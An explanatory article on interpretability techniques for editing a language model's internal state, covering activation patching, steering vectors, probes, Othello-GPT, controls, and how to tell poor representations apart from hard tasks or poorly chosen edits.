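# Setting a language model's internal state to change its behaviour, and how far the result depends on how well the state is represented

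## What it means to set a model's internal state

Setting a language model's internal state is a technique from interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A researcher changes some of the numbers inside the model while it processes a text, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with what the model produces without the change. The researcher chooses the new numbers to represent a different situation, such as a game piece on another square or a different running total. If the output then fits the new situation, the replaced numbers probably had something to do with the original one. Often the output barely changes, which is much harder to interpret.

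### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its layers refine that vector in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

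In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each token coming next.

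Neither part of a layer throws away the vector it receives. It adds its own output on top, so each token position has a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out in full. Leaving aside some rescaling between layers, it comes to this for layer 12:

residual stream after layer 12 = starting vector + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + … + (attention 12 + MLP 12)

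*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers pass information along by writing to the stream and reading from it, and the stream itself does no processing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in separate subspaces. The information a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

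The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because every layer already works by adding a vector to it, so later layers read a researcher's addition along with everything else. But attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so an edit at one token can affect only that position and the ones after it. And if the layers have already copied the relevant information to another position, an edit at the original position won't change the copy.

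### The state of a task

Suppose a prompt describes a robot that starts out facing north, moves forward, turns left and moves forward again. The robot is now west of where it started, but it would be east if it had turned right. Working this out requires keeping track of the robot's square and heading after each move, and those two facts together are the state. In general, a state is the value of a variable that the task depends on, such as a board position, a running total, or which task the model is performing (translating into Spanish or putting verbs into the past tense, for instance).

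The order of the moves matters in the robot task. "Turn left, forward, forward" and "forward, forward, turn left" contain the same moves but end in different places. Researchers choose tasks with this property because a model cannot solve them by counting moves. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses an abstract version in which counting the moves gives one part of the state, but the other part, a single hidden bit, depends on their order. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses sequences of reshufflings of three or five objects, and the model must report the order of the objects after each reshuffling.

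The task defines the state, but the model may not store it where a person would look. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on their task, and the models' behaviour fitted a scheme that combines neighbouring moves into blocks, then the blocks into larger blocks, layer by layer. Some models first computed a simpler property of the answer and then used this scheme for the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models update the state one move at a time. In the idealised version of the scheme, the activation at the eighth move holds the net effect of the last two moves after one layer, of the last four after two layers, and the full state only after three, so a researcher who tried to change the full state at the second layer would not find it there.

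### Reading activations and editing them

Researchers commonly use two tools to read activations without altering them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a variable from activations. To build one for a robot's heading, a researcher collects activations from many robot prompts, labels each with the heading, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation to show which token the model would output if processing stopped there.

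A logit-lens reading is an approximation, since an activation can make a model give an answer that the lens doesn't rank first. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, at layer 20 of one model. Yet when they copied that activation into a run on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

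That copying operation is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the basic procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher chooses two similar prompts that call for different answers, runs the model on one of them (the donor run), and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt (the recipient run), replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one, and looks at how the output changes. In the robot example, the donor prompt has "right" where the recipient prompt has "left", and the researcher checks whether the answer changes from "west" to "east".

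A patch tests only the difference between two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can reveal. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that deal with the language.

A steering vector is a fixed direction that the researcher adds to activations to move behaviour towards a target. There is no donor run for the particular prompt. A widely used recipe, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes, takes the average activation over prompts that have some property, subtracts the average over prompts that lack it, and adds the result to the residual stream, multiplied by a chosen strength:

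edited activation = original activation + strength × steering vector

For the robot, that would mean the average over east-facing prompts minus the average over west-facing ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the favourable case, in which the two sets of activations form clearly separate clusters, so the difference between their averages is a good approximation of the difference on any single prompt. A function vector is a steering vector built from activations on worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and is meant to make the model perform that task. Each of these edits has several variants, and each variant has its own controls.

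Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should change the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues find good support for this idea for some concepts and many counterexamples for others.

### Why reading is correlational and editing is causal

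A probe can predict the robot's heading perfectly from information that the model doesn't use. The word "right" in the prompt leaves traces in the residual stream, and a classifier can detect them whether or not any later layer does. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the fact that the probe is trained separately, on activations the model has already produced, and for a different purpose. High accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model's predictions depend on it.

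Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point in terms of causal inference. Evidence that two things go together does not settle whether changing one changes the other. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, it might be causing the refusal, but an earlier layer might instead encode something else that causes both the activation and the refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes to generate hypotheses, then confirm them by other means such as intervention.

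The features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into many small components, or features, and ranked these twice, by how heavily the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer is to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's weights therefore carried some information about what the model uses, but not much. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) similarly reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their variable well but picked out directions that failed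 when used for intervention.

An edit avoids the difficulty because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest of the run fixed, so any change in the answer comes from the edit. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this shows only that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the state changed, since an edit might push the output towards "east" while later layers still use the robot's old heading.

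### The normalised effect

To say how well an edit worked, researchers usually start from a margin: the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the alternative. For the robot, the target is "east" and the alternative "west". A positive margin means that the model favours "east". How far the margin moves depends partly on the model and the prompt, so a shift of three units may be most of what is possible in one case and a small fraction in another. The normalised effect corrects for this by dividing the change that an edit causes by the change that a reference intervention causes. With a complete donor run as the reference, it is

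normalised effect = (margin after the edit − recipient margin) / (donor margin − recipient margin)

In an invented example, the margin is −2 in the recipient run, +3 in the donor run and +1 after the patch. The normalised effect is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch moved the margin 60% of the way from the recipient's value to the donor's. The table lists the probabilities these margins imply and includes one further case.

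| Run (invented numbers) | Margin | Probability of "east" relative to "west" | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, no edit | −2 | 0.14 times | 0 |
| Recipient, edit that only scrambles the output | 0 | equal | 0.4 |
| Recipient, patched | +1 | 2.7 times | 0.6 |
| Donor | +3 | 20 times | 1 |

The scrambling edit damages the model until it has no preference between the two answers. This raises the margin from −2 to 0, an effect of 0.4, without setting any target state. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the two answers' scores separately. They still trust the margin more than a count of flipped answers. In the example, the answer flips once the effect passes 0.4, so in a count, an edit with an effect of 0.39 would be a total failure and one with an effect of 0.41 a complete success.

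The value can be negative, which means the edit moved the margin the wrong way, or above 1, which means it moved the margin further than the reference did. Studies also define 1 differently, so an effect of 0.5 in one paper may not equal 0.5 in another. Li and colleagues divide by the full difference between two unedited runs. Shih and colleagues average over prompts, then divide by the gain from a heavier intervention, which replaces the activation at the final token in a chosen layer and every layer after it.

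### When an edit does little

If the patch to the robot prompt had scored 0.05, one explanation would be poor representation quality. Representation quality is how reliably, separably and usably the activations encode a state. The encoding is reliable if the same heading produces similar activations from prompt to prompt, separable if different headings produce different activations, and usable if later layers can work with those activations. Belinkov complained in 2021 that papers used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. Several measures now exist, and they can give conflicting results.

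Another explanation is task difficulty, meaning how hard it is for the model to produce the right output even when the state it needs is available. If twenty more moves follow the edited one, a model could take on the new heading correctly and then make a mistake in a later move. Models often fail on long sequences. Those that Li and colleagues trained were essentially perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, after which their accuracy fell steeply. A wrong final answer is therefore not enough to show whether the state was missing or the remaining steps were too difficult.

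An edit to a model's internal state may do little because the model represents the state badly, because the task is too hard, or because the researcher chose the wrong layer, token or size of change. Research on setting a model's state repeatedly faces the problem of telling these explanations apart, since a low normalised effect is compatible with any of them or a mixture.

The choice of edit alone can greatly change the result. Shih and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Llama model prompts whose worked examples had shuffled answers, then tried to restore the intended task by editing activations at the final token. Replacing the activation at one layer with its counterpart from a correct prompt had a normalised effect of 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. Adding a function vector at the same layer had effects of 0.54 and 0.82, but the vector was 77 and 26 times as large as the change that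 normally separates the two kinds of prompt. The reference intervention, which replaced the activations at that layer and all later ones, produced the target answer on all 64 prompts for each model, so the task was evidently not too hard for them. The near-zero scores could mean that the one layer held a poor representation of the task, or that editing a single layer at a single token was not enough to restore it.

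## How a target state is written into the activations

Edits differ in how much of an activation they overwrite and in where the new numbers come from. Activation patching overwrites all of it:

edited activation = donor activation

The researcher needs a donor prompt whose tokens line up with the recipient's, but doesn't have to train anything or know how the model encodes the state. However, the donor's activation carries every difference between the two prompts. If the robot in the donor prompt has also taken an extra step forward, the patch changes the robot's square as well as its heading, and either change could explain a new answer.

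### Narrower edits

A subspace patch copies only part of the donor's activation. In the simplest case that part is the activation's length along one direction, v, which is itself one unit long:

edited activation = recipient activation + (donor's length along v − recipient's length along v) × v

If a model stored the heading along v and the square along other directions, this patch would turn the robot without moving it. The researcher first has to find v, often with distributed alignment search, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes. The researcher writes down an algorithm that could solve the task, picks one of its variables, and uses gradient descent to look for a subspace that has the same role in the model. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the patched model gives the same answer as the algorithm when the algorithm's variable is changed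 in the same way. Because the search optimises the output, it may find a direction that changes the answer through something other than the state.

Adding a steering vector, by contrast, shifts every recipient by the same amount, wherever it starts. Suppose west-facing prompts average −2 along v and east-facing prompts average +2, so the difference between the means is 4. Adding this difference moves a prompt at −3 to +1 and a prompt at −1 to +3. A prompt that already faces east, at +2, moves to +6, which may be further out than any activation the model normally produces. A subspace patch from a donor at +2 puts all three at +2. The researcher also chooses the steering vector's strength, and raising it until the answer changes can produce a vector many times larger than any natural difference, as happened with the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested.

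Both of these edits assume that the state lies along fixed directions. Gradient descent through a probe doesn't, because the probe can be nonlinear. The researcher chooses a target state, measures how far the probe's output is from it, and changes the activation in small steps that reduce this error:

edited activation = activation − step size × gradient of the probe's error

The search changes the activation and keeps the probe fixed, which is the reverse of how the probe was trained. If the probe is a flexible classifier, the search may find a small change that flips the probe's output without affecting anything the later layers use.

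### The Othello experiments

Researchers can check the state of an Othello game exactly. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, without the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

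Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20% at every layer. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%, so Li and colleagues used it to make their edits. For each test, they chose a position and a disc to flip, then adjusted the activation at the latest move by gradient descent. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the probe showed the original colour again at the next layer because attention was still bringing in information from earlier moves, whose activations they had not changed. The change persisted when they repeated the edit in five successive layers.

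If the edited board has N legal moves, the error for that edit is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move therefore counts twice, so an average error of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per hundred positions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the nonlinear probe was unnecessary. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75% when the labels were "black" and "white". To flip a disc, they added the probe's direction for "mine", multiplied by a scaling factor, to the residual stream at each layer. They also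 tried erasing discs by adding the direction for "empty".

| Edit to Othello-GPT | Change to the board | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent through nonlinear probe | Flip a disc, position reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent through nonlinear probe | Flip a disc, position unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
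| Gradient descent through nonlinear probe | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear probe's direction | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The network cannot have seen the unreachable positions in training, so it can't have been recalling a memorised game. Someone who had tried only the linear probe for black and white would have concluded that the network represented the board poorly, when the problem was the choice of labels.

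Adding a vector also required edits at several layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest this is because information from earlier layers stays in the residual stream, or because later layers reverse the edit. The edits still worked late in the game, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without an edit. This is a little surprising, because in late positions the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may have a second way of finding legal moves that doesn't need the whole board.

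Editing a single layer can be enough if it is the right one. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and edited the representation of the board at one layer at a time. They then measured how closely the output resembled the output for the target position. In an eight-layer network, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It did almost nothing in the last two layers, although a linear probe could read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. They attribute this to the network having already used the board by then. An edit at the layer where the probe was most accurate would therefore have failed, but that failure would have been little evidence of how well the network represents the board.

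### Editing a few neurons

A steering vector usually changes thousands of numbers at once. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, asked how few are enough to make a model start performing a task. Their neurons are the individual numbers that attention heads output at the last token, before the layer adds them to the residual stream. The edit is

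edited neuron = original neuron + scale × (mean with worked examples − mean without)

Each neuron has its own scale, which is zero for all but a chosen number of neurons. The neurons with nonzero scales may be spread over many layers.

The method first averages each neuron's activation over prompts with ten worked examples and over prompts with none. It multiplies the difference by a gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the correct answer, and keeps the neurons with the largest products. This first estimate is accurate only if neurons act independently and their effects are linear, so an optimiser then revises both the selection and the amount by which each neuron is scaled. It runs for up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points. When Ernst and colleagues tested some of the 16 most promising neurons for English–French translation in Llama 3.2, a few lowered the score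 of the correct answer, and the best scale for one neuron depended on how they set another.

The experiments covered 12 tasks on three models. Six tasks are "extractive", meaning the answer appears in the prompt (such as picking the fruit out of three words), and six are "abstractive", meaning the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the prompt (such as naming a country's capital). The table gives average accuracy on prompts without worked examples, counting an answer as correct if its first token is correct.

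| Model and task type | No edit | Function vector at its best layer | 64 neurons, first estimate | 64 neurons, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), abstractive | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), extractive | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 (8B), abstractive | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 (8B), extractive | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), abstractive | 0.01 | not applicable | 0.72 | 0.86 |
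| Gemma 3 (4B), extractive | 0.12 | not applicable | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Sixty-four neurons are 0.04% to 0.09% of those available, depending on the model. Editing 4 to 32 was often enough, and an edited model frequently matched the accuracy of the same model with ten worked examples in its prompt. Spreading the neurons over several layers helped when only a few were edited. With 64 or more, putting them all in a single layer a third of the way through the model worked about as well.

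The sparse edits and function vectors aren't fully comparable, because Ernst and colleagues fitted each edit to the correct answers of its own task, whereas a function vector is an average without such tuning. The edits in the "first estimate" column are closer to function vectors in this respect, since they use only a gradient and one shared strength, without optimising separate neurons step by step. They still beat the function vector in all four comparisons. But an edit chosen only to make the right answer more likely may do so without producing the state that ten worked examples would produce.

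### Controls

Copying an activation onto itself should leave the output unchanged. If it doesn't, the code may be writing to the wrong layer or token, or rounding errors may be large enough to matter. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured rounding error by repeating every run in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16. Differences between the two sets of results are noise, so an effect has to be much larger than these differences to count.

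The natural control for an added steering vector is a random vector of the same norm (length). If the random vector changes the answer as often as the steering vector does, the model was probably just easy to disturb. Some random vectors change the answer often by luck, so the researcher should test many and compare their effects with the steering vector's.

When a search picks an edit from a huge number of candidates, beating random directions is too easy a test. A fairer control repeats the search where there should be nothing to find. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) did this with one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They had searched that layer and found a direction that shifted the model's answers. They then replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.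 A successful search was therefore not evidence that the layer had learned anything about the task.

Another way to check a patch is to use donors that share the target value but differ in other respects. For example, a robot that starts facing north ends up facing east after either one right turn or three left turns. If the patch transfers the heading, both donors should change the answer to "east". If only one does, the patch is carrying something else, perhaps the word "right". If the recipient already faces east, neither donor should change the answer. Makelov and colleagues included this last requirement in their search by rewarding directions that kept the original answer whenever donor and recipient had the same value.

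### Completeness and selectivity

Controls show whether an edit does more than a comparable disturbance. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) directly measure an edit's completeness (how much of the target state it has put in place) and selectivity (how little else it has changed). They measure both with validation probes, which they train on different data from any probe used to make the edit.

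A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a property. Completeness is

completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's probabilities after the edit and the target

where the target gives the desired value a probability of 1. The distance is total variation, which for a property with two values is simply the difference in the probability of either one. Selectivity applies the same idea to a property that the edit should leave alone:

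selectivity = 1 − (distance between the probe's probabilities before and after) / (largest possible distance)

Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject of a sentence plural, and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that some other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability, which is 0.82 here. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

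One study tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the grammatical number of "boy", which determines the verb, and selectivity measures how well it leaves the number of "keys" alone. In the last layer, the best method was AlterRep, which pushes an activation across the boundaries of a set of linear probes, with a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. The best of the gradient methods, which limit how far each activation value may move, scored 0.89 and 0.40. INLP uses the same linear probes as AlterRep but removes the information they detect without replacing it. Its selectivity was 0.78, but its completeness was only 0.33.

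Canby and colleagues think that deletion does badly because no real sentence corresponds to its result. For example, every English subject is either singular or plural, so erasing a subject's number leaves a state that matches no real sentence. Their explanation favours edits that set a value over edits that erase one.

Gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. More reliable edits generally changed BERT's choice of verb more, but the gradient methods changed it most at strengths above their most reliable setting, where they also disturbed the other noun more. A less reliable edit can therefore change behaviour more, so a fair comparison of two methods would hold their side effects equal.

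Completeness depends on the validation probe, which may detect information that the model doesn't use. It also measures only the state just after the edit, which may not persist through later layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that probes at later layers can often recover a property that an edit removed from an earlier one. Similarly, an edit to Othello-GPT that had succeeded at one layer was gone at the next.

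### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues presented the random-weights result as part of a broader argument that a subspace patch can change the answer as if it had changed the state, but through a route the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a toy network of three hidden units. An input x gives the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero.

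Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that weights the first two units equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit, which normally carries the signal, would give the same output. The patch works because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second, which is normally inactive, affects the output.

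Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name, here John, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carries this position, inside that MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured what percentage of the margin between the right and wrong name each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference left on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

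| What the patch replaces | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next step ignores. For the MLP, the ignored space is large because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768. For the residual stream, the researchers defined the disconnected part as what the three most important later attention heads ignore. If the model really uses a direction, removing the disconnected part should not change the direction's effect, but in the MLP it removed most of the effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which includes the direction, slightly helped the model give the right answer.

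Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary in many directions, and that there is no reason to assume the next step uses all of them. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is a faithful place to patch. Without its disconnected part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject a good direction.

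But that figure depends on the length of the vector. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than one unit, and Wu and colleagues patch with it without rescaling it. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and rescaling brings the output back to 5. They state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The dormant direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is good.

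Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements in GPT-2 is stronger. The MLP patch removed 46.7% of the margin but changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and point to another study in which they changed about 85% of answers as intended. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts half the margin is important even if it changes few answers alone. On a prompt with the average margin, a reduction of that size would lower the odds for the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large change even though the model would still output "Mary".

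Makelov and colleagues also reported dormant pathways when they changed facts, such as the city a landmark is in. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that this may just produce a direction that returns the donor's answer. The objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, because Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names, places and sentence templates.

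The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their direction changed 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The residual stream is the safer place to set a state, because every update to a token position passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. If a subspace patch inside a single component works but replacing the component's whole activation does not, that is a warning sign.

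### Whether an effect survives other changes

An ordinary patch measures a component's effect while the components before it have their usual values. Researchers often reuse that number when they describe a larger mechanism, which assumes that it would stay the same if an earlier component changed. Kadu and colleagues devised a test of this assumption. Call the earlier component A and the later one B, and let Y(u, v) be the margin when A's output is u and B's is v, with 0 standing for the unedited output. The effect of setting B to v is normally Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0). Once A has changed, it is Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0). The four-point transport contrast is the difference between the two:

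contrast = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

In an invented example, the margin is 3.0 with no edit, 2.0 with only B edited, 2.5 with A edited and B held at its usual output, and 1.7 with both edited. Editing B lowers the margin by 1.0 when A is unedited and by 0.8 when A is edited, so the contrast is 0.2. Patching one component at a time doesn't provide the last two margins. When a researcher patches only A, B recomputes its output from the changed input instead of staying at its usual value.

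Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast in GPT-2 Small on the same name task. A was one of four attention heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, and B was one of three later heads that copy the remaining name to the output. Across 31 runs, each with 256 combinations of edits, the median run had a root-mean-square contrast of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the later head's typical effect. The contrast for a single combination could be much larger, and the largest in each run had a median of 17.4%. The researchers had to measure the contrasts directly because a model they fitted to ordinary patches predicted them with a median error of 7.45 logits, far worse than guessing zero.

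They then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast was below both of their size limits for all eight templates. The stricter limit was 1% of the full range of the later head's effect. In the first experiment, that range was about 6.5 times the typical effect. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to rounding error, so the whole result is exploratory under their own rules.

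The test also sets the later head's output by hand. It shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost by addition, but it cannot detect whether the earlier head changes what the later head writes. Earlier work had described the mechanism as that kind of change. Edits also do not always combine by addition. The neurons that Ernst and colleagues edited in Llama 3.2 interacted enough that the best strength for one depended on another, so an effect measured for one edit alone may not hold alongside other edits.

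## Whether the model computes from the edited state

When an edit changes the answer about the robot's heading from "west" to "east", adding an instruction to turn left before the question can help to show whether the edit changed the heading or only pushed the output. A left turn leaves a robot facing south if it started facing west, and north if it started facing east. A model that computes from the edited heading should therefore answer "north". If the edit only pushed the output towards "east", there is no reason to expect that answer.

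Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, the next operation on an edited activation can reveal a difference that was not apparent before.

Shih and colleagues build their experiments on this idea. If an edit at the very end of the network changes the answer, it has changed the output directly, but if an edit before the later layers does so, those layers have responded to it in some way. To show that the edit changed a state, a researcher has to write in a new value, vary the next operation, and find that the model gives the right result for that value under each operation.

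### A walk with a hidden bit

In the main task, the model reads a starting state and a list of moves, writes down the state after each move, and then gives the final state. Each of the eight possible states consists of a two-bit visible coordinate and one hidden bit. Every move flips one of the two visible bits, so counting how many moves flip each bit is enough to work out the visible coordinate. The hidden bit depends on the order of the moves.

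The moves follow the rules of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Shih and colleagues use the two eight-element groups in which the order of operations matters, the dihedral group D8 and the quaternion group Q8. D8 consists of the rotations and flips of a square. Giving the square a quarter turn and then flipping it leaves it in a different position than flipping it first. Q8 has the same visible coordinate but a different rule for the hidden bit.

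The exact rule depends on how one labels the states. One simple labelling of D8 gives these moves:

- Q flips the first visible bit. If that bit was 1 before the move, Q also flips the hidden bit.
- T flips the second visible bit. If the first visible bit was 1 before the move, T also flips the hidden bit.
- W undoes Q. It flips the first visible bit, and it also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 0.

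From visible bits 00 and hidden bit 0, written (00, 0), Q leads to (10, 0), and T then leads to (11, 1). In the opposite order, T leads to (01, 0), and Q then leads to (11, 0). Both routes end with the same visible bits but different hidden bits.

Suppose the model has written (11, 1), and a researcher changes the hidden bit to 0 inside the model without changing the written text. The next state depends on whether the model uses the edited 0 or the written 1.

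| Next move | Result from the written state (11, 1) | Result from the edited state (11, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Q | (01, 0) | (01, 1) |
| W | (01, 1) | (01, 0) |

An edit that simply favoured a hidden bit of 1 would match the last column for Q and fail for W.

### Editing the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 3,782 sequences of one to six moves, each in three wordings. In the main test, they give the model a correct record of the states so far and edit the residual stream at the token that holds the current hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28. The edit is a subspace version of a steering vector:

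edited activation = original activation + the part of (average for target state − average for current state) that lies in the subspace

The subspace has 16 of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. Shih and colleagues find it by comparing average activations for the two values of the hidden bit, using prompts they exclude from the test.

The basic measure is agreement, the share of prompts on which the model's next hidden bit fits the edited state. Counterfactual update selectivity is agreement minus the share on which that bit fits the original state. Flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, so if the model always outputs one of the two values, each output fits exactly one of the two states, and an agreement of 0.80 gives a selectivity of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

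Editing the chosen 16-dimensional subspace gave 0.80 agreement with the edited state in Q8 and 0.91 in D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions outside the chosen subspace, scored about 0.02, so the model almost always continued from the original state. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

Two further tests check whether the edit gives the model a state to compute from or only an answer. The move-swap test keeps the edited state fixed and changes the next move to one that should produce the opposite hidden bit. Its score is the share of answers that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the alternative move. A model whose answers did not depend on the move would score zero.

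The other test checks whether the model is just copying an answer stored in the activation. The prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing states, so the activation at one state might already contain the next answer. Shih and colleagues copy in the activation from a real occurrence of the target state, chosen so that the donor's next move gives the opposite hidden bit from the recipient's. In the example above, the donor might be at (11, 0) with W next, while the recipient has Q next. Copying the donor's answer would give a hidden bit of 0, but applying Q to the donor's state gives 1. In Q8, the model applied the recipient's move on 80% of prompts and followed the donor's continuation on 20%. In D8, the figures were 90% and 10%.

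All three results held up in Mistral-7B, a model from a different family.

| Test | Qwen, Q8 | Qwen, D8 | Mistral, Q8 | Mistral, D8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Actual move minus alternative move | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Recipient's move minus donor's continuation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

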